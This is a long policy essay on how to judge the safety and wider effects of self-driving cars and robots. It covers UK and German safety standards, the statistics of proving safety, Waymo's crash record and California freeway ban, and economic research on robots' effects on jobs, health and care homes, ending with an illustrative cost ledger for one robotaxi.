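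The Department for Transport's draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes holding self-driving cars to the safety standard of a careful and competent driver, and no higher. The Law Commissions had offered two other options: as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. When the previous government consulted on the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents favoured it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adding one to the emerging international rules would delay the cars and their benefits.

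The draft tests how a car behaves rather than how often it crashes. A car should control itself well, anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules, deal properly with other road users and adapt to conditions. The department reasons that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and that road safety will therefore improve. That inference can fail if a car performs well in tests but has a rare fault that nobody thought to test for. The annual review of the whole fleet's performance, which the Act also requires, is therefore essential.

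### A procedure borrowed from drug approval

Neither test gives makers a method for showing that the balance is positive. Researchers have adapted one from PrOACT-URL, a procedure for weighing the benefits and risks of medicines. The procedure came out of a project funded by the European Medicines Agency. Medicines are a closer match for self-driving cars than aviation, which the researchers considered first, because regulators approve medicines on limited data and rare side effects appear only afterwards. In aviation, a pilot supervises the autopilot, while the occupant of a self-driving car may be reading.

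The procedure has eight steps. For a system that drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Problem.** The maker describes the system, the roads and weather it can handle, and the crashes it could affect.
2. **Objectives.** The system must be safer than a human driver, and the risks it removes must exceed those it creates.
3. **Alternatives.** The maker describes how safe the motorway would be without the system.
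4. **Consequences.** The maker estimates what would happen with and without it.
5. **Trade-offs.** A committee drawn from different departments of the company weighs the good effects against the bad.
6. **Uncertainty.** The maker reports how far poor crash data or an imperfect simulation could change the balance.
7. **Risk tolerance.** The licensing authority decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
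8. **Linked decisions.** The authority checks whether its decision fits earlier ones and what precedent it would set.

After launch, the maker monitors the cars and feeds what it learns back into the first step.

The third step compares the system only with its absence. A government should also compare it with other measures, such as lower speed limits or better emergency brakes on ordinary cars, which might save as many lives. The fifth step leaves the weighing to a committee whose members' employer profits from a favourable answer. The authority can correct this in the last two steps, but only if it sees the maker's reasoning and data as well as the result.

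The fourth step is difficult because the maker has to finish it before the cars have a crash record. The most promising method is simulation, in which a model of a human driver and the car's real software are tested in the same traffic. Replaying real crashes would start the simulation too late. A German database of reconstructed crashes, for example, covers only the last five seconds before each impact, and by then an automated car might have been driving at a different speed or keeping a longer gap. The simulation therefore has to begin earlier and generate its own traffic, which requires a realistic model of how people drive, both normally and in emergencies.

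A measure of the safety benefit also has to include the risks that automation adds. For example, if the motorway system signals the driver to take over and he doesn't respond, it might brake gently to a halt in its lane. That is better than driving on with nobody in charge, but it leaves a stationary car on a motorway.

### Which crashes, and which human driver

The basic measure is the average distance between collisions,

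*d = m / n*

where *m* is the distance driven in a year and *n* is the number of collisions in that year. The balance is positive if *d* is larger for the self-driving car than for human drivers.

One can also count collisions per mile instead of miles per collision, which makes comparisons easier. A car that goes 1 million miles between collisions instead of 750,000 has 25% fewer collisions per mile. One that goes 500,000 instead of 250,000 has 50% fewer, although the gain in distance is the same.

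The researchers include in *n* every collision that the system could affect. Counting only those that were the driver's fault seems fair, but courts often disagree with the police about fault. The count includes some collisions outside the system's working range. For example, a driver who crashed at 180 km/h would have avoided the crash by switching on a system that never exceeds 130 km/h.

Crash statistics cover all traffic, including drivers who are drunk, tired or new to driving, and they reflect the protection of guardrails and airbags. They are the right benchmark for the German rule, which depends on whether harm falls. Applying the British rule requires the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, but nobody records how many kilometres those drivers travel. The benchmark also improves as more ordinary cars get automatic emergency braking, so a system that is safer than human drivers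 today may not be in ten years.

A target based on a single year's collisions also depends partly on chance. On German motorways, the average distance between fatal collisions involving a passenger car ranged from 591 to 782 million km, depending on the year, so two companies with identical systems could face quite different targets if they started in different years. The researchers suggest averaging five years and setting the target two standard deviations above that average. They would also add a second margin for engineering uncertainty, which can shrink as data accumulate.

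### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Suppose fatal collisions happen at random, on average once every *d* km. The chance of having none in *x* km is then exp(−*x*/*d*). To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, one needs a distance so long that a car with the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a death:

exp(−*x*/*d*) ≤ 0.05, so *x* ≥ *d* ln 20 ≈ 3*d*

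For German motorways, the required distance is about 1.8 to 2.3 billion km without a fatal collision. One fatal collision would raise it to about 4.7*d*, or 2.8 to 3.7 billion km.

If a company sold 5,000 cars a year, and each drove 5,000 km a year on motorways under automated control, the cars would cover about 310 million km in five years. At the human rate, they would have around 280 collisions, 33 of them with injuries, so the company could learn a good deal about crashes in general. But they would have covered only about a sixth of the shorter distance needed to assess deaths.

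A car that is safer than human drivers could also fail this requirement. A car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of covering 3*d* without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a car is dangerous.

RAND, an American research institute, made the same calculation for the United States in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's own death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because nearly a hundred deaths would have to occur. The German distances are four to five times RAND's 275 million miles, mainly because motorways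 have fewer deaths per kilometre than American roads as a whole, and a fleet has to drive further to show that it is safer than traffic with a lower death rate.

RAND concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before launch. Commercial fleets have since gathered the evidence that test fleets could not, by driving among the public before that safety was established.

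### What Waymo's crash record shows

The largest body of published safety evidence comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes on ordinary streets, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

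| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

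Some of the counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts, treating the human rate as exact, so they allow for chance but not for a mistaken benchmark. Chance plainly does not explain the difference between Waymo's rates and the human rate.

Injury crashes fell most among those involving a single vehicle (97%) and those between vehicles at junctions (96%). They fell least among rear-end collisions (48%), which account for 88 crashes, nearly half of the injury crashes that remain. In many of these, another driver may have hit the Waymo, but a car that stops unexpectedly can contribute to such a crash without being at fault.

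An independent study reaches a similar conclusion with less favourable figures. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covers crashes between 2021 and 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

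Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. By city, crash rates were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

### Disputes about the benchmark

Waymo's San Francisco result depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark there and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but its cars have similar injury crash rates in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmarks are very different, at 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo weights the human rate towards the districts where its taxis drive most. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend on how well the weighting captures the danger of those streets. The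 institute's 35% figure for San Francisco also includes crashes without injuries, so it does not contradict Waymo's 90%.

Waymo also adjusts the human rate of injury crashes upward because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy, which probably understates its safety advantage in those categories.

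Waymo's cars are also newer and better maintained than the average car, but their age explains very little of the safety benefit. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million driverless miles with claims for human drivers. The rate of bodily injury claims was 92% lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than for human drivers in recent models.

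The taxis also sometimes drive with nobody inside to injure. According to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries, which supports this reply.

In the same report, the pressure group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety points out that Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, and that Waymo's cars have driven only a tiny fraction of that in their whole history. This objection is weak for injuries, because the precision of a comparison depends mainly on how many crashes the smaller fleet would be expected to have, and a thousand expected crashes is plenty. The objection is much stronger for deaths, and for conditions the taxis have rarely driven in, such as snow.

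The evidence on injuries is now good enough to say that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate. Even the independent study depends on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish, but the company would have to have overstated that mileage about fivefold to produce the whole effect on injuries. For self-driving cars in general, Zipper (2026) is right to answer "We Don't Know" in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*

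The British standard of a careful and competent driver is harder to apply. Waymo has a computer model of a driver who is sober and watching the road, but cannot calculate a crash rate from it because the mileage of such drivers is unknown. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than the careful drivers. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if their rate were less than about a fifth of the average. Some drivers may be that good, but a regulator could reasonably expect Waymo's cars to meet the standard on ordinary streets.

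### Deaths, recalls and the freeway ban

Too few deaths have occurred to support any such conclusion. At RAND's national rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. In August 2026 Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars, none of which was considered the car's fault. One figure is for deaths and the other for collisions, and they do not cover exactly the same places and months. Even if the figures were directly comparable, three events would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from a fifth of the national one to three times as high. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

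Individual cases show that a car can be involved in a death without being at fault. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A human driver in the Waymo's place could hardly have saved him. The death that most harmed the industry's reputation involved an Uber test car. It struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel, as NBC Bay Area noted in its coverage of the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, which occurred in January 2025.

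A crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 is a harder case. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) gives the company's account that a child ran into the road and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation. An impact at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy of one at 17, so the fast braking probably prevented something much worse. But a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside an elementary school. The crash can therefore be evidence that the car does better than an average driver but falls short of the British standard.

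Self-driving cars sometimes cause harm in ways that human drivers rarely would. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, that stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency services lifted it off. Almost any human driver would have moved the car when the boy screamed.

Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's taxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the corrected software was fully deployed. The recall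 filing reported no collisions, so these incidents do not raise the injury figures. Unlike the behaviour of one bad human driver, a fault in shared software can recur in every car that runs it.

Road works have caused the most serious regulatory action so far. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May, and it resumed them later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's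 freeways on 11 November.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the episodes were "largely isolated". Before lifting the ban, California wants proof that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

In earlier disputes, Waymo has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes. That figure does not address California's concern because it excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate analysis. The ban is compatible with the safety record because a car can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still be unsafe at freeway speed among road workers. Under a licence that specifies places and circumstances, as the British Act requires, safety in these two settings would be assessed separately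 from the start.

### Other companies' cars

Waymo's record shows that a self-driving car can be safer than the average driver, but not that other companies' cars are. In data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police, Zoox had ten, and the remaining companies had ten between them. None of these firms publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether ten crashes is a good record or a bad one. IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of self-driving cars.

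Differences in sensors, software, maps and caution about where to drive could affect the results. The British draft likewise cites Waymo's figures as specific to one operator. The results apply even less to driver-assistance systems that need a person to watch the road, because people find watching monotonous and their attention drifts.

A regulator could solve much of this problem at little expense by requiring companies, as a condition of their licence, to publish every crash and their driverless miles by city and road type. A company that wants to rely on the positive risk balance would then have to show that its own cars have one.

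### The cost of waiting

If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road also leads to deaths. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) made this argument by comparing allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of simulated futures, allowing them earlier nearly always saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades. Fleets take years to grow, and the study assumed that cars improve with use, so starting earlier makes both happen sooner. Waymo cites the study as a reason not to wait for perfect technology, and the British government uses a similar argument against a higher standard.

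The case for admitting self-driving cars early depends mostly on how it affects later cars, because the direct benefit of the early cars is small. Suppose the early cars are 10% safer and drive 10% of all miles. They then cut deaths by 1% a year, and starting five years early prevents 5% of one year's deaths. Suppose also that a mature fleet is 90% safer and drives half of all miles, cutting deaths by 45% a year. If crashes by the early cars caused a public backlash that delayed the mature fleet by six weeks, the delay would cancel the early gain. If early experience brought the mature fleet forward by six weeks, the gain would double.

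The safety benefit also depends on what the cars replace. More driving could offset safer driving, though Waymo considers this unrealistic because total mileage would have to rise by more than 80%. But the source of the passengers matters more than the total mileage. Because the taxis' injury crash rate is 82% below that of human drivers, they reduce the number of such crashes as long as more than about 18% of their miles, including empty ones, replace miles that people would have driven. A service that mostly replaced private cars and human-driven taxis would easily exceed that share, but one that drew nearly all its passengers from trains and buses would fall short.

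The German commission goes beyond permitting the cars and says that introducing them may be "socially and ethically mandated" if it can reduce harm. The strongest case for such a duty is that a government that bans a safer car leaves some people to die in crashes that the car could have prevented. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public can learn who was killed by a robotaxi but not who died because of a ban.

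However, other measures could also meet a duty to reduce deaths. Waymo estimates that automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That would prevent around an eighth of crashes without putting any driver out of work. Waymo replies that society can pursue both, since private investors pay for its cars. This is a good reason to permit the cars, but not to require them. The commission similarly distinguishes between introducing the cars and forcing people to use them, and finds a legal obligation to use them "ethically questionable" if it reduces people to elements in a network.

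The duty also applies only if the balance is positive for the car and road in question. On the streets of Phoenix or Los Angeles, a ban on Waymo's taxis would now need a good justification, because it would probably lead to more injuries. On California's freeways, nobody yet knows whether the ban increases or reduces deaths, and the known failures in construction zones are reason enough to keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has fixed them.

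## Counting effects on workers and bystanders

Waymo's crash record leaves out the other effects of self-driving taxis. A self-driving taxi could pass both the German and the British safety tests and still put drivers out of work, draw passengers off buses and use more electricity than the car it replaced. These effects belong in *H*, the harms and costs of the robot, but a test of how well the robot does its job doesn't measure them. Waymo has little reason to measure them, since they fall mostly on people who neither bought the robot nor rode in it.

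Measuring these effects is also difficult. Researchers could randomly choose which care homes receive a robot seal, but they can't assign robots to half the towns in a country. Economists instead look for places or industries that received more robots for reasons unrelated to how their workers were already doing. They then compare what happened to people there, including those who never worked near a robot, with what happened to people where fewer robots arrived.

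Industrial robots have the longest record of effects on workers and bystanders. They weld, paint and stack goods, mostly in factories. Many repeat a programmed motion with little sensing, so they are less autonomous than the robots that builders now propose. Their record is good evidence of what happens to workers when machines take over tasks, but weaker evidence about machines that move among the public.

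### Jobs and wages in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 American commuting zones, which are areas where most residents also work, between 1990 and 2007. In that period American firms added about one robot per thousand workers. The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by industry and country but not by town, so the two economists estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries:

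*exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's workers) × (robots added per thousand workers in that industry)*

Suppose car makers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A zone with a tenth of its workers in car plants then has an exposure of 2, and a zone with no car plants has an exposure of 0.

A simple comparison of these zones could mislead, because a struggling American industry might buy robots to cut costs. The robots would then look like the cause of a decline that had already begun. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot installations in the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, since a purely American problem would not affect those installations. They also checked that the exposed zones had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and they controlled for Chinese imports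 and the decline of routine jobs.

One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to zones without the robot. Most of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing, in work such as construction, shops and personal services, because people who had lost income spent less locally.

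The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and from returns on capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that wages fall by 0.42% and employment by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot and about 400,000 jobs in all. These estimates rely on a model as well as on data, because a comparison between towns cannot by itself reveal an effect that all towns share. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, for example, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%, and they advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones.

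The main weakness of this evidence is that the car industry's share of employment explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots between zones, so anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could be mistaken for an effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated the car industry from the rest, they found that employment fell by 0.46 points per unit of exposure from the car industry and by 0.37 points per unit from other industries. The second estimate is less precise but still clearly negative, which answers much of the objection. When they extended the period to 2014, the employment effect was 40% smaller and the wage effect 40% larger, so some of the lost jobs may have come back at lower pay.

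The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the robot industry, called the study "wrong", according to The Robot Report. It pointed out that employment in the American car industry rose by 22% between 2013 and 2018, while the world's stock of robots rose by about 65%. But the car industry was still recovering from a deep recession in 2013, and the rise in employment doesn't show how many people it would have employed without the robots, which the federation would need to establish.

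### Productivity across countries

Higher productivity could outweigh the jobs lost to robots, because it lets a country produce more with the same work. In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) measured this effect in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, or about 5% over the 14 years. They also found that robots lowered prices and did not significantly reduce total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell. In a summary of an earlier version, they attributed about a sixth of productivity growth to robots.

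To separate cause from coincidence, "Robots at Work" calculates the share of each industry's hours that went to occupations robots could replace. Industries with a larger share had more reason to buy robots once the technology improved. A second measure uses the share of tasks that involve reaching and handling. The weakness of both measures is that an industry full of replaceable work, such as car making, differs from an industry without such work, such as education, in many ways besides robots.

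Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran Graetz and Michaels's analysis on manufacturing and mining alone, where nearly all the robots are. Those industries added an average of 1.8 robots per million hours worked, while the others added 0.03. Graetz and Michaels had ranked industries by how many robots they added, which gives tiny differences near the bottom as much weight as large ones near the top. In an earlier version of the 2021 paper, also called *Robots at work*, the data are so uneven that the gap between the median and the 95th percentile is almost 90 times the gap between the 5th percentile and the median.

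In the smaller sample, the estimated effect on productivity halved and the fall in prices was no longer significant. The effect on wages changed from positive to negative once Bekhtiar and colleagues allowed for the age and sex of the workforce. The relationship between the reaching-and-handling measure and robot adoption also reversed, so the measure is unsafe to use. Bekhtiar and colleagues estimate that the total contribution to productivity was about a third lower, which would be roughly 0.25 points a year instead of 0.37. That is still a large benefit from one kind of machine, but anyone who cites Graetz and Michaels to argue that robots raise pay is relying on their least robust finding.

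### Countries where displacement was smaller

German industry uses more robots per worker than American industry, but total employment held up better in Germany. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that each additional robot displaced roughly two German manufacturing jobs, but growth in local service jobs offset the loss. It suggests that the balance between jobs lost and gained depends on demand, exports, domestic suppliers and how quickly production expands.

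People can lose out even when employment is stable. Bekhtiar and colleagues note that the burden in Germany fell mainly on young people entering the labour market. A school leaver who would have had a factory apprenticeship takes a job in services instead, perhaps at lower pay, and this is not recorded as a redundancy.

In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021) studied French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017 and found that automation increased employment, even among unskilled production workers. However, they measured investment in industrial equipment, which includes machines that don't replace anybody, so the result is weaker evidence about robots than about equipment in general.

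Studies of individual firms also tend to overstate the benefits of robots. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarises evidence that French and Spanish firms with robots grew at the expense of their competitors. A researcher who studies only the firms with robots will see them hiring and miss the layoffs at their competitors.

The best recent evidence on individual workers comes from the Netherlands. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) linked records of robot imports to the tax records of 333,000 people who worked in industry between 2009 and 2020. Firms that adopted robots produced about 15% more and employed 4% more people than similar firms, but the share of their income that went to labour fell by about 5 percentage points. Wages fell by 5.4% for workers who did tasks a robot could do, such as routine manual work, and rose by 3.4% for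 their colleagues.

Much of that gap existed before the robots arrived, because the adopting firms already employed people with higher earning potential in jobs that robots could not do. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same workers over time, the loss shrank to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. Robots at one firm also reduced employment at its competitors. The estimated differences are probably too small, because a firm counts as an adopter only if it has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, and one that bought from a Dutch dealer would count as having none.

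The next robots may affect a similar group of people. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores American occupations by how far robots could perform their tasks. It finds that the most exposed jobs tend to pay little, require little education and involve little creative work. The scores forecast where robots could be used and do not count lost jobs, but they give governments a reason to look at cleaners and packers before engineers.

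There is much less evidence on warehouse workers and drivers than on factory workers. Driverless taxis have probably had no visible effect on national employment so far, since Waymo had fewer than 4,000 of them in June 2026. But drivers in Phoenix or San Francisco could already be losing fares, and a study of their earnings could use the same method as the study of Rwanda's drones.

### Injuries and mental health

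Safer work is one of the best reasons to install a robot, and the evidence from factories mostly supports it. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, used injury rates that about 80,000 American workplaces a year reported to the federal safety regulator between 2005 and 2011. They estimated exposure to robots the same way Acemoglu and Restrepo did, again using robot adoption in Europe to isolate the effect of the technology.

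An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, or 1.34 robots per thousand workers, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, which is 16% of the average rate. The reduction came from manufacturing, where injuries fell by 28%. Places that later received more robots had not already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001. But injuries that keep people off work, the most serious category, did not change significantly, and the sample over-represents dangerous industries.

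The effect also looks too large for the robots to have produced it directly. Manufacturing employs about a tenth of American workers, so if all the robots were there, 1.34 robots per thousand workers overall would be about 13 per thousand in manufacturing. Those 13 robots would have prevented 17.5 injuries a year, or 1.3 each. Three factory workers, the number Acemoglu and Restrepo assume one robot replaces, have only about 0.2 injuries a year combined. Either each robot made work safer for many people who kept their jobs, or the estimate includes other improvements in the same factories.

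Gihleb and colleagues value the injuries prevented at about $1.7 billion a year. They applied the average fall in injuries to everyone who worked in the United States in 2011, although they found a significant fall only in manufacturing. They also spread an already annual reduction over seven years. The first error raises the total and the second lowers it. Applying the manufacturing estimate to about 12 million manufacturing workers gives roughly $1.3 billion a year by 2011, so the published total may be about right, though partly by luck.

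The same robots seem to have harmed people's health outside the factory. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5% and days of reported poor mental health by 14.9%. Suicides did not rise significantly. Robots actually increased by about a quarter of a standard deviation over the period, which implies about 3% more of these deaths and 4% more days of poor mental health. The main doubt is that opioids were spreading through many industrial towns in the same years. The effect remained after adjusting for Chinese imports and for trends in manufacturing areas, but neither adjustment measures the supply of drugs.

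German data help explain the harm to Americans. Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 workers from 1994 to 2016 and measured each worker's exposure by the robots in their initial industry, so that changing jobs could not distort the result. Greater exposure reduced disability by 5% and physically demanding work by 4%, with no significant effect on mental health or life satisfaction. Americans therefore seem more likely to have suffered from losing jobs and income, or from fearing that loss, than from working alongside robots, which should have harmed Germans too. If so, a government can keep much of the safety benefit and avoid much of the harm by protecting people's livelihoods.

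### Japanese nursing homes

Care robots are more like the machines that governments now want to buy than welding arms are. A care home that buys them may be richer or better run than one that doesn't, which could explain any difference in staffing. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka) therefore compares Japanese regions with different robot subsidies, since a generous subsidy leads some homes to buy robots they would not otherwise have bought. Robots increased the number of carers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to keep staff. The published version (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports the same.

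The method works only if the subsidies affect staffing through robots and in no other way. It would fail if, for example, the regions most worried about a shortage of carers subsidised robots and also helped homes to recruit.

The first version also found that regular nurses earned less per month in homes with robots. Eggleston and colleagues consider this consistent with a lighter burden of care. Pay could have been lower because nurses worked fewer night shifts, which some would welcome, but others would miss the money. Without data on hours, we cannot tell whether to count the lower pay as a benefit or a harm.

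Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, used repeated surveys that recorded which robots each home had and which tasks they did. Employment and retention rose with robot adoption, most of all for non-regular carers and for robots that monitor residents. Carers moved towards tasks that need a human touch. In the working-paper version, Lee and colleagues also associate robots with fewer pressure ulcers and less use of restraints. But in a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they report more falls in homes with robots that help residents to move. Residents who start walking again have more chances to fall, so a fair account would also record how much they walk.

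James Wright's fieldwork gives a very different impression. In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, Wright, who wrote *Robots Won't Save Japan*, describes seven months in a Japanese care home that tried out three robots: Hug for lifting, PARO for comfort and the humanoid Pepper. He calls the attempts to introduce them failures. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes his observation that the robots "themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start them, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them in use and put them away afterwards.

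Both accounts can be right, partly because they concern different machines. The statistical results are strongest for monitoring devices, which typically monitor a bed or a room and alert staff. Wright studied robots that somebody had to bring to a resident and supervise. Nobody has to fetch a bed sensor, but it also doesn't move or handle anything. On a strict definition it is not a robot, so some of the best evidence for care robots may be evidence for sensors instead.

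The studies also address different questions. A survey gives an average over many homes, some of which may have put their robots away, while Wright could see why one home stopped using its robots. He could also observe the minutes of extra work that a count of employees leaves out, but he could not tell from one home how common that extra work is.

Extra work for staff could help explain why homes with robots employ more people. APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from Stanford University, treats the staffing results as good news for a country short of carers. That is true if robots keep people in the profession who would otherwise have left it. But if the additional carers came from other homes, the shortage has moved rather than shrunk, much as robots in French factories moved jobs between competitors. Researchers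 would have to count carers across whole regions to find out which happened.

### Energy, materials and waste

Robotics papers rarely mention environmental costs, but the calculation is not difficult. If making and scrapping a robot causes emissions *M*, running it causes *e* a year for *T* years, and it does *Q* units of useful work in its life, then

*emissions per unit of work = (M + eT) / Q*

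A buyer should compare this figure with the same figure for the alternative. *Q* is the number most likely to surprise her. A lifting robot that staff soon abandon takes as much metal, electronics and batteries to make as a successful one, but does almost no lifting. Materials are similarly wasted when a companion robot stops working because its maker shuts down the server. A robot that lasts ten years and accepts spare parts could easily be the greener choice, even if it uses more electricity.

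Autonomy also takes energy, because the robot must run sensors and computers. Suppose an electric taxi drives 50,000 miles a year at an average of 15 mph, uses 0.3 kWh per mile to move, and has sensors and computers that draw 1 kW. It needs 15,000 kWh for driving and about 3,300 kWh for the equipment, or 22% more. Smoother driving could offset some of this increase, while empty trips between passengers would add to it. The extra electricity would matter little if the taxi replaced a petrol car, but there would be no petrol saving to offset it if the taxi replaced a similar electric one.

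### A ledger for one self-driving taxi

Waymo's cars have had 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. At that rate, the same taxi driving 50,000 miles a year prevents about 0.155 injury crashes a year, or one every six and a half years, if it replaces miles that drivers of average safety would have driven.

The figures in this example are invented. Passengers pay $120,000 a year for the taxi's rides. With human drivers, $80,000 went on their pay and $40,000 on the car, which left no profit. The self-driving car, with its remote staff and depot, costs $90,000 a year, so the company now makes a profit of $30,000. The drivers find other work that pays $40,000 in total. Preventing an injury crash is worth $100,000.

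| Entry | Per taxi per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 0.155 fewer, worth $15,500 | Measured crash rates; assumed mileage and value |
| Company's profit | $30,000 more | Estimate |
| Drivers' income | $40,000 less | Estimate |
| Electricity for sensors and computers | 3,300 kWh, already paid for out of fares | Estimate |
| Deaths prevented | Unknown | Too few deaths so far to compare |
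| Drivers' health | Unknown | Factory robots had different effects in the US and Germany |
| Pollution and scrap | Unknown | Depends on the power supply and how long the parts last |
| Passengers drawn from buses and trains | Unknown | Needs a survey of riders |

The entries with a dollar value add up to a gain of $5,500. If the drivers had found equally good jobs at once, the gain would be $45,500. If they earned less than $34,500 elsewhere, there would be a loss. The drivers' income elsewhere is therefore the most important number in the ledger, and the taxi company doesn't collect it.

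Adding the labour saved to the company's profit counts the same money twice, because the $30,000 of profit is what remains of the $80,000 saved on labour after the company pays $50,000 more for the machine. A promoter who added both to the $15,500 of safety benefits could claim a total of $125,500, which would make the case look far better than it is. That total also leaves out the drivers, who used to earn the money saved on labour. Saved wages benefit society only to the extent that the drivers use their time for something else of value, and the ledger already includes that value in what they earn next.

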